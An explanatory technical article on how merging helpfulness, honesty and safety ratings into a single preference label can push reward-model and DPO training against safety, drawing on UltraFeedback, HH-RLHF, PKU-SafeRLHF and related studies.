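# Collapsing multi-axis annotations into one preference label: how it can work against safety in reward-model training, and how separate objectives are kept apart

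## Reward models, preference pairs and rating axes

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants. They train the reward model itself on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a preference label that marks one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how to get the most effective poisons. Answer A starts with "Sure" and goes on to explain, while answer B declines in one line. A is better on quality and clarity, but B is better on harmlessness. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to let one of these considerations override the other, and in the published illustration the verdict favors B.

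An annotator who cared more about informativeness, or a formula that averaged several ratings, could have made A the chosen answer instead. The training item would still have consisted of two texts and a mark for the chosen one, without recording which consideration decided the choice.

An axis is a quality of an answer that annotators rate separately, such as helpfulness, honesty or safety. Scalar collapse reduces several ratings, or several criteria in one person's head, to one number or one preference label. This does little harm when one answer is better on every axis. The poisons pair is a harder case because its label trains the reward model, and later the assistant, to trade one axis against another.

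### How a preference label trains a reward model

Developers usually start from a language model that already writes fluent text and add a small output layer that produces a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. Nobody tells the network what that number should be. The data contain only comparisons, so training needs a rule that connects scores with comparisons, and the usual choice is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt it reads:

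P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The training loss, known as the Bradley-Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what the annotator actually did:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

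Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the full answer about poisons a score of 1.5 and the refusal 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the scores imply that annotators would choose the full answer 73% of the time. If the label marks the full answer as chosen, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it marks the refusal, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The strength of the push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the predicted probability of the answer that was not chosen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Because the prompt, answers and starting scores are the same in both cases, the label alone determines whether training raises or lowers the full answer's score relative to the refusal's.

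This loss is still in ordinary use. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained fifty-four reward models with it in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. The resulting scores can predict how often annotators will prefer one answer to another, at least on data like the training data. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared score differences with how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring answer. The match was very good for models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. It was slightly worse for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, because their score differences were a little too small for how often the models were right.

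The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by such a prompt-dependent shift imply the same preferences and the same best policy. A score of 1.5 on the poisons prompt therefore cannot be compared with a score of 1.5 on a request for a cake recipe, and no fixed threshold on a plain Bradley-Terry score separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

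### From scores to the assistant's behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the long-established algorithm. A newer one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) surveys these methods and argues that the direction of training depends largely on how developers generate, judge and package the answers, not on the algorithm alone.

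The standard objective is to earn a high average reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. A constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

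If the reference model produces the two earlier answers about poisons equally often, and the reward model scores the full answer 1 point higher than the refusal, then with β at 1 the best policy gives the full answer about 2.7 times as often as the refusal. With β at 0.1, it gives the full answer about 22,000 times as often. Real training runs may not reach this optimum, but a small difference in score, perhaps the result of a judgement that could have gone either way, can lead the policy to choose one answer almost every time.

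Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above also works backwards: given a policy and its reference model, one can compute the reward for which that policy would be optimal. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that trains the policy straight from the labelled pairs:

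loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair contrary to the label. This weighting is sensible if the labels are sound, but if a label marks the dangerous answer as chosen, then the more strongly the policy favours the refusal, the larger the update against it. With RLHF, developers have a separate reward model that they can test on risky prompts before the policy learns from it. DPO has no such model, so errors in the labels affect the policy directly.

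### Ratings, rubrics and the main datasets

A preference label can come from a direct comparison of two answers or from separate scores for each. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use the term relative rating for a judgement about which of two answers is better, and absolute rating for one answer's score on one axis, such as 4 out of 5 for honesty. Binarization easily converts absolute ratings into relative ones, but it loses information. In their example, a pair with scores of 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 3, so the scores can't be recovered from the label.

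It also matters whether the rater followed a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. UltraFeedback, the dataset at the centre of the dispute over collapsed labels, contains judgements made with and without a detailed rubric. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected about 256,000 answers to some 64,000 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on four axes: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received a description of every grade on each axis. On instruction-following, for example, 1 means an irrelevant answer and 5 means one that meets all the requirements. In a separate request, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and then gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, but the instructions defined only the two ends of that scale, worst and best. The overall score is also an absolute rating, but it records a general impression,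 and the instructions left the weighting of different qualities to GPT-4.

UltraFeedback's four axes do not include harmlessness, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add conversations about safety. They warned that models trained on the data might still behave unethically under adversarial prompts. If later researchers find that UltraFeedback's labels disagree with a safety rubric, that would not mean GPT-4 graded carelessly, because it was never given that standard.

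Experts' overall preferences do not always follow their own safety scores. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two medical answers and also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing harmlessness score (−1 or −2) in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference, received one in 6.8%. However, the preference order was not the exact reverse of the safety order, since the third most preferred model, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest failure rate at 5.0%. The models also faced different mixes of cases, so comparisons between any two of them are only approximate.

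Two NVIDIA datasets resemble UltraFeedback in structure but use human raters. *HelpSteer* (2023) has about 37,000 answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, under guidelines that define every rating level. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on the same five axes. Neither dataset has a safety axis. Separate axes also may not hold separate information. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, while helpfulness and verbosity are almost unrelated, at 0.06.

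Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from the 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, uses different conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, so no pair is labelled on both. In the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which then counts as the rejected one. Anthropic gave them no detailed rubric and largely let them use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

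BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from a group at Peking University, have two verdicts on the same pair. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 361,903 comparisons in which annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, after checking each answer against 14 categories of harm. The team gives the example of a detailed recipe for methamphetamine, which ranks high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF extends the scheme to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Its 166,800 preference annotations include both the two separate verdicts and a single combined one, which makes it unusually convenient for studying what the combined verdict leaves out.

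These datasets all came out by the end of 2024 but are still in use. *CleanRM* (October 2026), a paper on training reward models with noisy labels, uses HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. In the same month, Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 monthly downloads of HH-RLHF and over 500 public reward models trained on it.

### Two senses of safety inversion

A safety inversion on a single pair is a preference label that favours the answer the safety rubric ranks lower. For example, the poisons pair is inverted under any ordinary safety rubric if its label favours the full answer.

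An inversion is a label that conflicts with a rubric, and the rubric may be wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova give an example in which a user asks about an email and one of the two answers is a refusal. Their reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons treats the request as a privacy violation and scores the refusal higher, while the models trained on helpfulness, or on both, score the informative answer higher. By the first model's standard, a label that marks the informative answer as better would be an inversion, though many readers would call it correct.

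To test a whole dataset, researchers have a safety scorer (a person with a rubric, or a model trained on safety judgements) rank the two answers in every pair. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. A dataset shows safety inversion when this rate falls below 50%, the level expected by chance. *Helpful or Safe?*, the best-known direct test of this kind, reports a rate of 45.2% for a sample of UltraFeedback.

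A dataset with 60% agreement is not inverted as a whole, but up to 40% of its pairs may be. Ties also lower the agreement rate, even though they are not inversions. Suppose a rater using a five-point scale scores 100 pairs, and the chosen answer scores higher in 30, lower in 20 and the same in 50. The agreement rate is 30%, far below 50%, although the labels match the rubric more often than they contradict it. For coarse ratings, a better measure is therefore the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores strictly worse, which Elhassan and colleagues call the safety contradiction rate. In this example it is 20%. Models that output scores with many decimal places rarely produce ties, so 50% agreement is a fair dividing line for them.

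A safety scorer ranks every pair it receives, even two harmless recipes for the same cake, and that pair counts as much toward the agreement rate as a pair about poisons. An agreement rate below 50% therefore does not mean that more than half of the chosen answers are dangerous.

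## Turning several ratings into one preference label

UltraFeedback contains five GPT-4 scores for every answer, one on each of four axes and a separate overall score. The standard forms of the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO use a winner and a loser instead of scores, so someone has to decide how to pick the winner from these numbers.

The simplest rule is to average each answer's axis ratings and mark the answer with the higher mean as chosen. A weighted sum lets some axes count more. For example, a developer might give safety twice the weight of helpfulness. With either rule, anyone who has the ratings can see why an answer won and can recompute the labels with different weights without paying for new ratings.

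Alternatively, the rater can do the weighing, as GPT-4 did when it gave each UltraFeedback answer an overall score and Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they picked one of two answers. Even detailed instructions may leave the weights unspecified. For example, Argilla, a company that makes open-source tools for labelling data, supplies a prompt that instructs a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The prompt lists correctness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following as factors to consider, but not safety, and the model has to determine how much each factor counts.

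Researchers have struggled to find out whether ratings or preferences train better reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that public datasets contained one or the other, so nobody could compare the two on properly matched data. They therefore released preferences to go with HelpSteer2's existing ratings.

### From four ratings to Zephyr's training pairs

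Cui and colleagues took UltraFeedback's prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Pythia-12B. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, such as one on honesty, to make the answers more varied. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together when it rated them on each axis, and it had to give a reason for every score. It gave each answer an overall score without seeing the other three.

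Four answers make six possible pairs, but Hugging Face kept only one pair per prompt when it prepared the data for Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), it used the answer with the highest GPT-4 score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

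Zephyr's version uses only the overall score, in which GPT-4 had already combined the four axis ratings. Because the rejected answer is drawn at random, it may be nearly as good as the chosen one or, where two answers share the top score, rated equally good by GPT-4.

Argilla's staff found a fault in these scores while browsing the data. They sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's rating and noticed that some top-rated answers were poor. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were highly negative, yet their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla soon identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, told the Zephyr team and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

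The 2,000 errors affect less than 1% of the 256,000 answers, but the selection rule gives each one as much influence as possible, because no other answer can score higher than a false 10. If every faulty answer belonged to a different prompt, about 3% of the 64,000 pairs could have a bad answer marked as chosen. The opposite error would do less harm, because a good answer with a false score of 1 would almost never be the chosen answer and would have only a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one.

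While work on the original scores continued, Argilla made new pairs from the mean of the four axis ratings and trained its own model, Notus, on them. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, an annotated list, includes this version and two successors. One leaves out prompts that overlap with the TruthfulQA benchmark, and the other keeps every rejected answer instead of a random one. Argilla's repair both removed the false 10s and replaced GPT-4's unstated weighting with equal weights, so comparing a model trained on Zephyr's pairs with one trained on Argilla's can't show which change caused any difference between them.

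The Allen Institute for AI used a similar rule for its open model Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe in which four models answer each prompt and GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four axes. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the answers with a lower mean, so the two are never tied. The final training sets held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

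The Tülu team also tried five judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers. The resulting models differed little, with average benchmark scores from 56.6 to 57.3 and safety scores from 61.6 to 62.8. The experiment did not vary the rating axes.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) still used the four-axis mean when it compared ways of selecting the two answers in each pair. With UltraFeedback's prompts and the usual rule, which pairs the best of four answers with a random other, DPO raised a model's mean score on four benchmarks by 0.036, from a base of 0.506. Pairing the best answer with the worst from a larger pool raised it by 0.111. Melikidze and colleagues think that wide quality gaps give a clearer training signal than narrow ones. But their benchmarks cover mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat, but not safety,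 and an answer can score far higher on the four-axis mean and still be the more dangerous of the two.

### How the other axes outvote safety

Suppose each axis i has a weight w_i, and let d_i be answer A's rating on that axis minus answer B's. The weighted scores of the two answers then differ by

D = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_n d_n

If D is positive, A is the chosen answer, and if D is negative, B is. Dividing by the number of axes to get a mean changes the size of D but not its sign. Now suppose that B is the safer answer, so that the safety difference d_s is negative. Moving the safety term to the other side shows when the label goes against safety:

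sum of w_i d_i over the other axes > w_s × |d_s|

The following invented ratings fit a pair in which A complies with a dangerous request and B mostly declines.

| Axis | A | B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Honesty | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Instruction-following | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | −4 |

A wins by 4.5 to 3.5 on the average of UltraFeedback's four axes. Adding safety as a fifth axis with the same weight produces a tie at 3.8, because A leads by a total of 4 points on the first four axes and trails by 4 on safety, the widest gap the scale allows. B wins only if safety has more weight than each of the other axes.

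If there is no safety axis, w_s is zero and any lead on the other axes, however small, decides the label. Safety can still affect the label indirectly. A dangerous answer may contain falsehoods and lose marks for truthfulness, but a refusal tends to lose marks for instruction-following because it doesn't do what the user asked.

Training on labels that give safety zero weight need not make a model less safe, though. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a safety score of 91.8 for the Tülu 2 model before preference training and 91.9 after training on 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs. The score fell to 87.5 after training on only the pairs whose prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. With only the pairs from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises, it was 92.2. Differences of a fraction of a point may be noise, but the ShareGPT result suggests that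 the effect depends a good deal on the prompts.

The choice of axes also sets weights. In the example, helpfulness and instruction-following both favour A by 3 points, probably because A did what the user asked. If a single axis replaces these two, A's mean with safety included is 3.5 and B's is 4.25, so B wins without any extra weight for safety. In general, k axes that rise and fall together give their shared quality k times the weight of a single axis. Such overlap also occurs in real ratings, as the close match between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 shows. Overlap can also favour the safer answer, as it does here with honesty and truthfulness. Merging those two as well narrows B's lead slightly, to 4 against 3.33.

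Keeping only the sign of D hides how close the two answers scored. With whole-number grades on four axes, the mean moves in steps of 0.25, so a one-point difference on one axis can decide between two otherwise equal answers.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, examined a Mistral model on Zephyr's version of UltraFeedback and found that the margin between the two answers' rewards was close to zero for most pairs. Those rewards are implied by the model itself, so the margins don't show how close GPT-4's ratings were.

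Developers can keep the size of the win if they want it. Cui and colleagues put it back into the loss when they trained UltraRM, their own reward model:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here m is the gap between the two answers' ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger m makes the loss push for a larger gap between the scores. Sun and colleagues instead adjust a margin for each pair during training, so that clear-cut pairs count for more and doubtful ones for less. These methods recover how much A won by, but not that it won despite a 4-point deficit on safety. For a pair like the one in the table, a margin would only strengthen the push towards A.

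A developer could try to prevent this by giving safety a very large weight. If the other four axes each have a weight of 1, A can lead on them by at most 16 points (4 on each axis). Safety therefore needs a weight above 4 for a 4-point safety gap to always outweigh that lead, and above 16 for a 1-point gap to do so. But at a weight above 16, safety decides every pair in which the safety ratings differ. A much better cake recipe would then lose to a worse one if it was rated lower on safety for not mentioning that the tin will be hot.

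### The case for a single verdict

Probably the best argument for asking raters for one overall verdict is that people adjust the trade-off to the situation without having to write it down. A sensible person would give the hot tin almost no thought and the poison a great deal, whereas a sum with fixed weights treats a point of safety the same in every conversation. Weights that a model learns to vary with the prompt might avoid this problem. Asking for an overall verdict also means that nobody has to choose and defend a set of weights.

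A single verdict also takes less work to collect. Argilla gives an example pipeline in which GPT-4 supplies only an overall rating, which avoids separate requests for each axis. A human rater makes one decision instead of four or five. Song adds that training that keeps several objectives separate tends to converge more slowly and less stably than training on one number.

An overall score needn't be much worse as training data than the mean of separate ratings. Cui and colleagues trained one version of UltraRM with the mean of the four axes and another with GPT-4's overall score, then tested how often each agreed with human preferences in four other datasets. On average, the version trained with the mean agreed 71.0% of the time, and the version trained with the overall score 69.9%. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

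Cui and colleagues suggest that separate axes give a more precise assessment, or that GPT-4 was more consistent when it saw four answers together. The false 10s may be another cause, if they were still in the scores used for this experiment. UltraFeedback supplied only 45% of the training pairs, which probably made the two models more alike. Because the tests measured agreement with people's general preferences, they can't show which labelling method does better when helpfulness and safety conflict.

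The usual objection to a single verdict is that it also weights the axes, and that the rater chooses those weights unseen. In the table, a rater who prefers A is behaving as if safety weighed no more than the other axes, at least for that pair, while one who prefers B is behaving as if it weighed at least as much. A later user can't tell from the label which weighting the rater used, or whether the same rater would have decided differently at another time. Song makes a related point about training. When several criteria are combined into one number, the policy has to optimize a fixed trade-off between them, and improving on one can mean getting worse on another. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs to find out which trade-off UltraFeedback's labels contain.

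This reply is a persuasive objection to keeping only the overall verdict, but a weaker objection to asking for one. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* gave both an overall preference and separate scores, so Elhassan and colleagues could see that the most preferred model often failed on harmlessness. They could not have seen that conflict from the verdict alone. Openly chosen weights can also be bad, but they are easier to criticize and change.

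### Merging several annotators' judgements

When several people rate the same answers, developers usually merge their judgements too, so the label hides disagreements between people as well as between axes. Raters often disagree. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers as a win, a tie or a loss. Any two students agreed on only 55% to 58% of the pairs, where chance would give 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average and with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. In a follow-up comparison, the researchers dropped every pair on which the students gave three different verdicts. Majority voting made the standard more stable there, partly because it left out the most contested pairs.

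Disagreement about safety may reflect more than carelessness. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found contradictions among safety labels from demographically diverse annotators. Existing methods of merging the labels left the contradictions in place and erased differences between groups of annotators, including groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

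If 30% of annotators belong to a group that regularly finds a certain kind of answer harmful, and everyone else finds it acceptable, a majority vote will produce the merged label "acceptable" every time. The group's view then has no influence on the training data, whereas a proportional share would be 30%.

Expert labels are not a simple solution to disagreement among raters. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared safety ratings from more than 100 crowdworkers with "gold" labels from trust and safety specialists, using 350 conversations between people and chatbots. The disagreements followed patterns that random mistakes would not produce, connected with the dialogue's structure, its content and the reasons raters gave. The paper recommends using the crowd's disagreement instead of trying to eliminate it.

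The method of merging can also decide which answer wins. Suppose three annotators each add up their own axis ratings. Two of them put A ahead by 1 point, and the third, who noticed a danger the others missed, puts B ahead by 4. A majority vote chooses A, but averaging the three differences (A minus B) gives −0.67, which favors B. Averaging preserves the strength of the third annotator's objection, but it also lets one careless or extreme rater overrule two careful ones. If a dataset keeps every annotator's ratings, later users can try both methods and examine the pairs where the results differ.

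## Testing the labels against a safety rubric

*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 ICML study, used 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to test whether the labels reflect a general notion of quality or one particular way of settling conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

The study used two reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B is a plain Bradley-Terry model that gives a single general score. ArmoRM-8B, from Wang and colleagues' *Interpretable Preferences*, has 19 heads, small output layers that each predict one kind of rating. A gating network weights the heads according to the prompt. ArmoRM supplied two of the three rankings, one from its combined score and one from its safety head alone, which was trained on BeaverTails to predict whether an answer is safe.

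Skywork's score agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 73.0% of the pairs, and ArmoRM's combined score agreed on 74.6%. The safety head agreed on 45.2%, which is below chance (p = 0.033). The study cautiously describes the results as "consistent with" labels that encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

### How far below chance

The safety head agreed with the labels on 226 of 500 pairs, or 45.2%. Random choices would give a rate at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in thirty. The 95% interval runs from about 40.8% to 49.6%, so the true rate for the whole dataset could be clearly below chance or almost equal to it. The gap between the safety head and the two general scores is much more certain, since their intervals start at about 69% and 71%.

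A correlation gives a better idea of how strong these relationships are. Let X be the difference in quality that lies behind a label, so that the label favors answer A when X is positive, and let Y be the scorer's score for A minus its score for B. If X and Y are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, then

agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

To see why, we can rescale both variables to have variance 1 and write Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X is positive on one half of the plane, and Y is positive on another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs of X and Y therefore differ in two wedges of that angle, which together take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. The agreement rate is the remaining share, 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which equals the expression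 above.

By this formula, 74.6% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70, and 73.0% to about 0.66. The safety head's 45.2% corresponds to −0.15, with a range from about −0.29 to −0.01. The normal assumption is rough here, because a head trained on yes/no labels probably gives most ordinary answers similar scores. Even so, a correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The labels are nearly unrelated to the head's ranking. They disagree with it slightly more often than they agree, but they are far from regularly picking the more dangerous answer.

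Agreement near 50% would have been unsurprising, because GPT-4 never rated UltraFeedback's answers for harmlessness. Labels made without an axis should agree with it about half the time, unless that axis is correlated with the ones the labels are based on. A rate below 50% shows a trade-off against safety only if the shortfall is related to safety.

### Whether the scorers are independent of UltraFeedback

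The 74.6% figure is weak evidence that an outside judge would reproduce the labels, because ArmoRM was trained on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues used about 240,000 of its ratings for the heads and about 340,000 of its pairs for the gating network. ArmoRM's base model was itself a reward model from the project described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), and both of that project's training mixtures include UltraFeedback. The project's version of UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs from 63,591 prompts, or 89% of the pairs possible with four answers per prompt. Most of the 500 test pairs were therefore probably in ArmoRM's training data.

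The safety head uses the same underlying network. *Helpful or Safe?* correctly describes BeaverTails as a separate corpus, but the network learned the features that the head uses partly from UltraFeedback's preferences. That overlap would more likely raise the head's agreement with the labels than lower it, so it doesn't explain the 45.2%.

Skywork's independence from UltraFeedback is less clear than the study suggests. The study describes the model as trained without UltraFeedback, but according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first stage of data preparation drew on Preference 700K, a collection of eight public datasets. UltraFeedback is the largest of the eight, with about 43% of the pairs, according to the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). At this stage, the Skywork team had language models judge pairs again,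 guided by human-verified examples, so the labels used to train Skywork may differ from UltraFeedback's. The 73.0% figure is therefore better evidence than the 74.6% figure, but it isn't a fully independent check.

The 73% agreement is also respectable, since even careful judges don't always agree. Liu and colleagues had people without language-model tools re-annotate pairs that already had verified human labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models on their own matched 75% and 63%. These pairs were different from UltraFeedback's, but the results suggest that 73% is about as much agreement as one can expect from a second set of labels.

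*Helpful or Safe?* calls the two general scorers "helpful-leaning", but that description fits ArmoRM's combined score poorly. On the safety section of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, this score ranked the better answer first 92.2% of the time. It may agree with UltraFeedback on three pairs out of four because clear conflicts over safety are uncommon in UltraFeedback, or because ArmoRM learned UltraFeedback's verdicts on those same pairs during training. The published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

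### What the safety head may have ranked

UltraFeedback's prompts come from general collections, which *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) lists as UltraChat, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, TruthfulQA, FalseQA and FLAN. Many random pairs probably don't involve safety, but they still count toward the agreement rate.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of pairs in which one answer really is safer, and a the agreement rate on those pairs. If the head's ranking of all the other pairs is no better than a coin toss, then

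overall agreement = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.5

If half of the pairs differ in safety, a must be about 40% to produce an overall rate of 45.2%. If a fifth differ, a must be 26%. If a tenth differ, a must be 2%, which means the labels favor the less safe answer in almost every such pair. If fewer than 9.6% differ, no value of a can produce 45.2%, so either sampling error or some consistent pattern in the ordinary pairs must account for part of the result. Sampling error could account for much of it, because at the upper end of the interval, 49.6%, an a of 46% is enough even if only a tenth of the pairs differ in safety.

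Length may be one pattern in the ordinary pairs. In the pairs that *RLHF Workflow* built from UltraFeedback, preferred answers average 279.5 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones 211.1. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the sibling of BeaverTails, preferred answers are slightly shorter, averaging 70.4 tokens to the rejected answers' 74.6. A head that learned from this kind of data might associate brevity with safety, since refusals are usually short.

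A modest length bias could bring a scorer's agreement with the labels below 50%. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of UltraFeedback's pairs, and a scorer that does not measure safety ranks the shorter answer higher 62% of the time. It would agree with the label on 38% of the pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and on 62% of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 62% = 45.2%.

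Length bias could instead have raised the measured agreement. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads are strongly correlated with verbosity, and they subtract a correction for it. The correction affects only the combined score, so a test that reads the safety head directly gets the raw value. If that head also favors long answers, length made it agree with UltraFeedback's labels more often, and a comparison of equally long answers would show less agreement than 45.2%.

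Refusals are another possible explanation. If a weak model declines a harmless request, GPT-4 can reasonably give the answer a low score, while a safety head may well give it a high one. The pair then counts as an inversion under the safety head's scores, but training on it does no obvious harm.

Other researchers can check most of this easily. UltraFeedback is public, and the ArmoRM page on Hugging Face includes code that prints each head's score and weight. They can rerun the test on several thousand pairs, sort them by length and read the pairs with the widest safety gap.

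### Clinicians who gave both kinds of judgement

The clinicians' comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* don't require a separate safety model, because the same person picked the better answer and scored both answers on harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues compared the two judgements within each pair, so the uneven mix of cases between models matters less here.

There were 5,162 pairs for harmlessness. The chosen answer scored strictly worse than the rejected one in 4.0% of them and no better in 46.0%, so the two tied in 42.0% and the chosen answer was strictly better in 54.0%. The table gives the same breakdown for all four criteria, along with two agreement rates calculated from it, one with ties broken at random and the other with ties left out.

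| Criterion | Pairs | Chosen better | Tied | Chosen worse | Agreement, ties broken at random | Agreement, ties left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 79.5% | 96.7% |
| Uncertainty management | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 78.1% | 96.1% |

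The clinicians' preferences agree with their own harmlessness scores 54% of the time if ties count as disagreements, 75% if ties count as half, and 93% if ties are excluded. A reward model rarely produces ties, so the 75% figure is in effect the one that applies to it. Even a model that perfectly copied the clinicians' harmlessness judgement would therefore match their preferences only about 75% of the time, much the same as the general scorers did on UltraFeedback.

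UltraFeedback's labels agree with the safety head only 45.2% of the time. Random tie-breaking can't explain this, because it pulls a rate towards 50% but can't push it below 50%. Either preference and safety are related differently in the two datasets, or the head measures something clinicians would not call harmlessness.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their within-pair rates support a narrower claim, that a preference often carries no information about safety but seldom contradicts it. In 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher on any criterion. The 4.0% contradiction rate may understate how often preference and safety conflict. A clinician who has just picked an answer may score it generously on everything. Medical answers also tend to be good or bad on all criteria, and the study found that those with poor accuracy or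 harmlessness scores usually scored poorly on the rest. When someone requests a poison, however, the features that make an answer helpful also make it dangerous.

### Surface features and flipped labels

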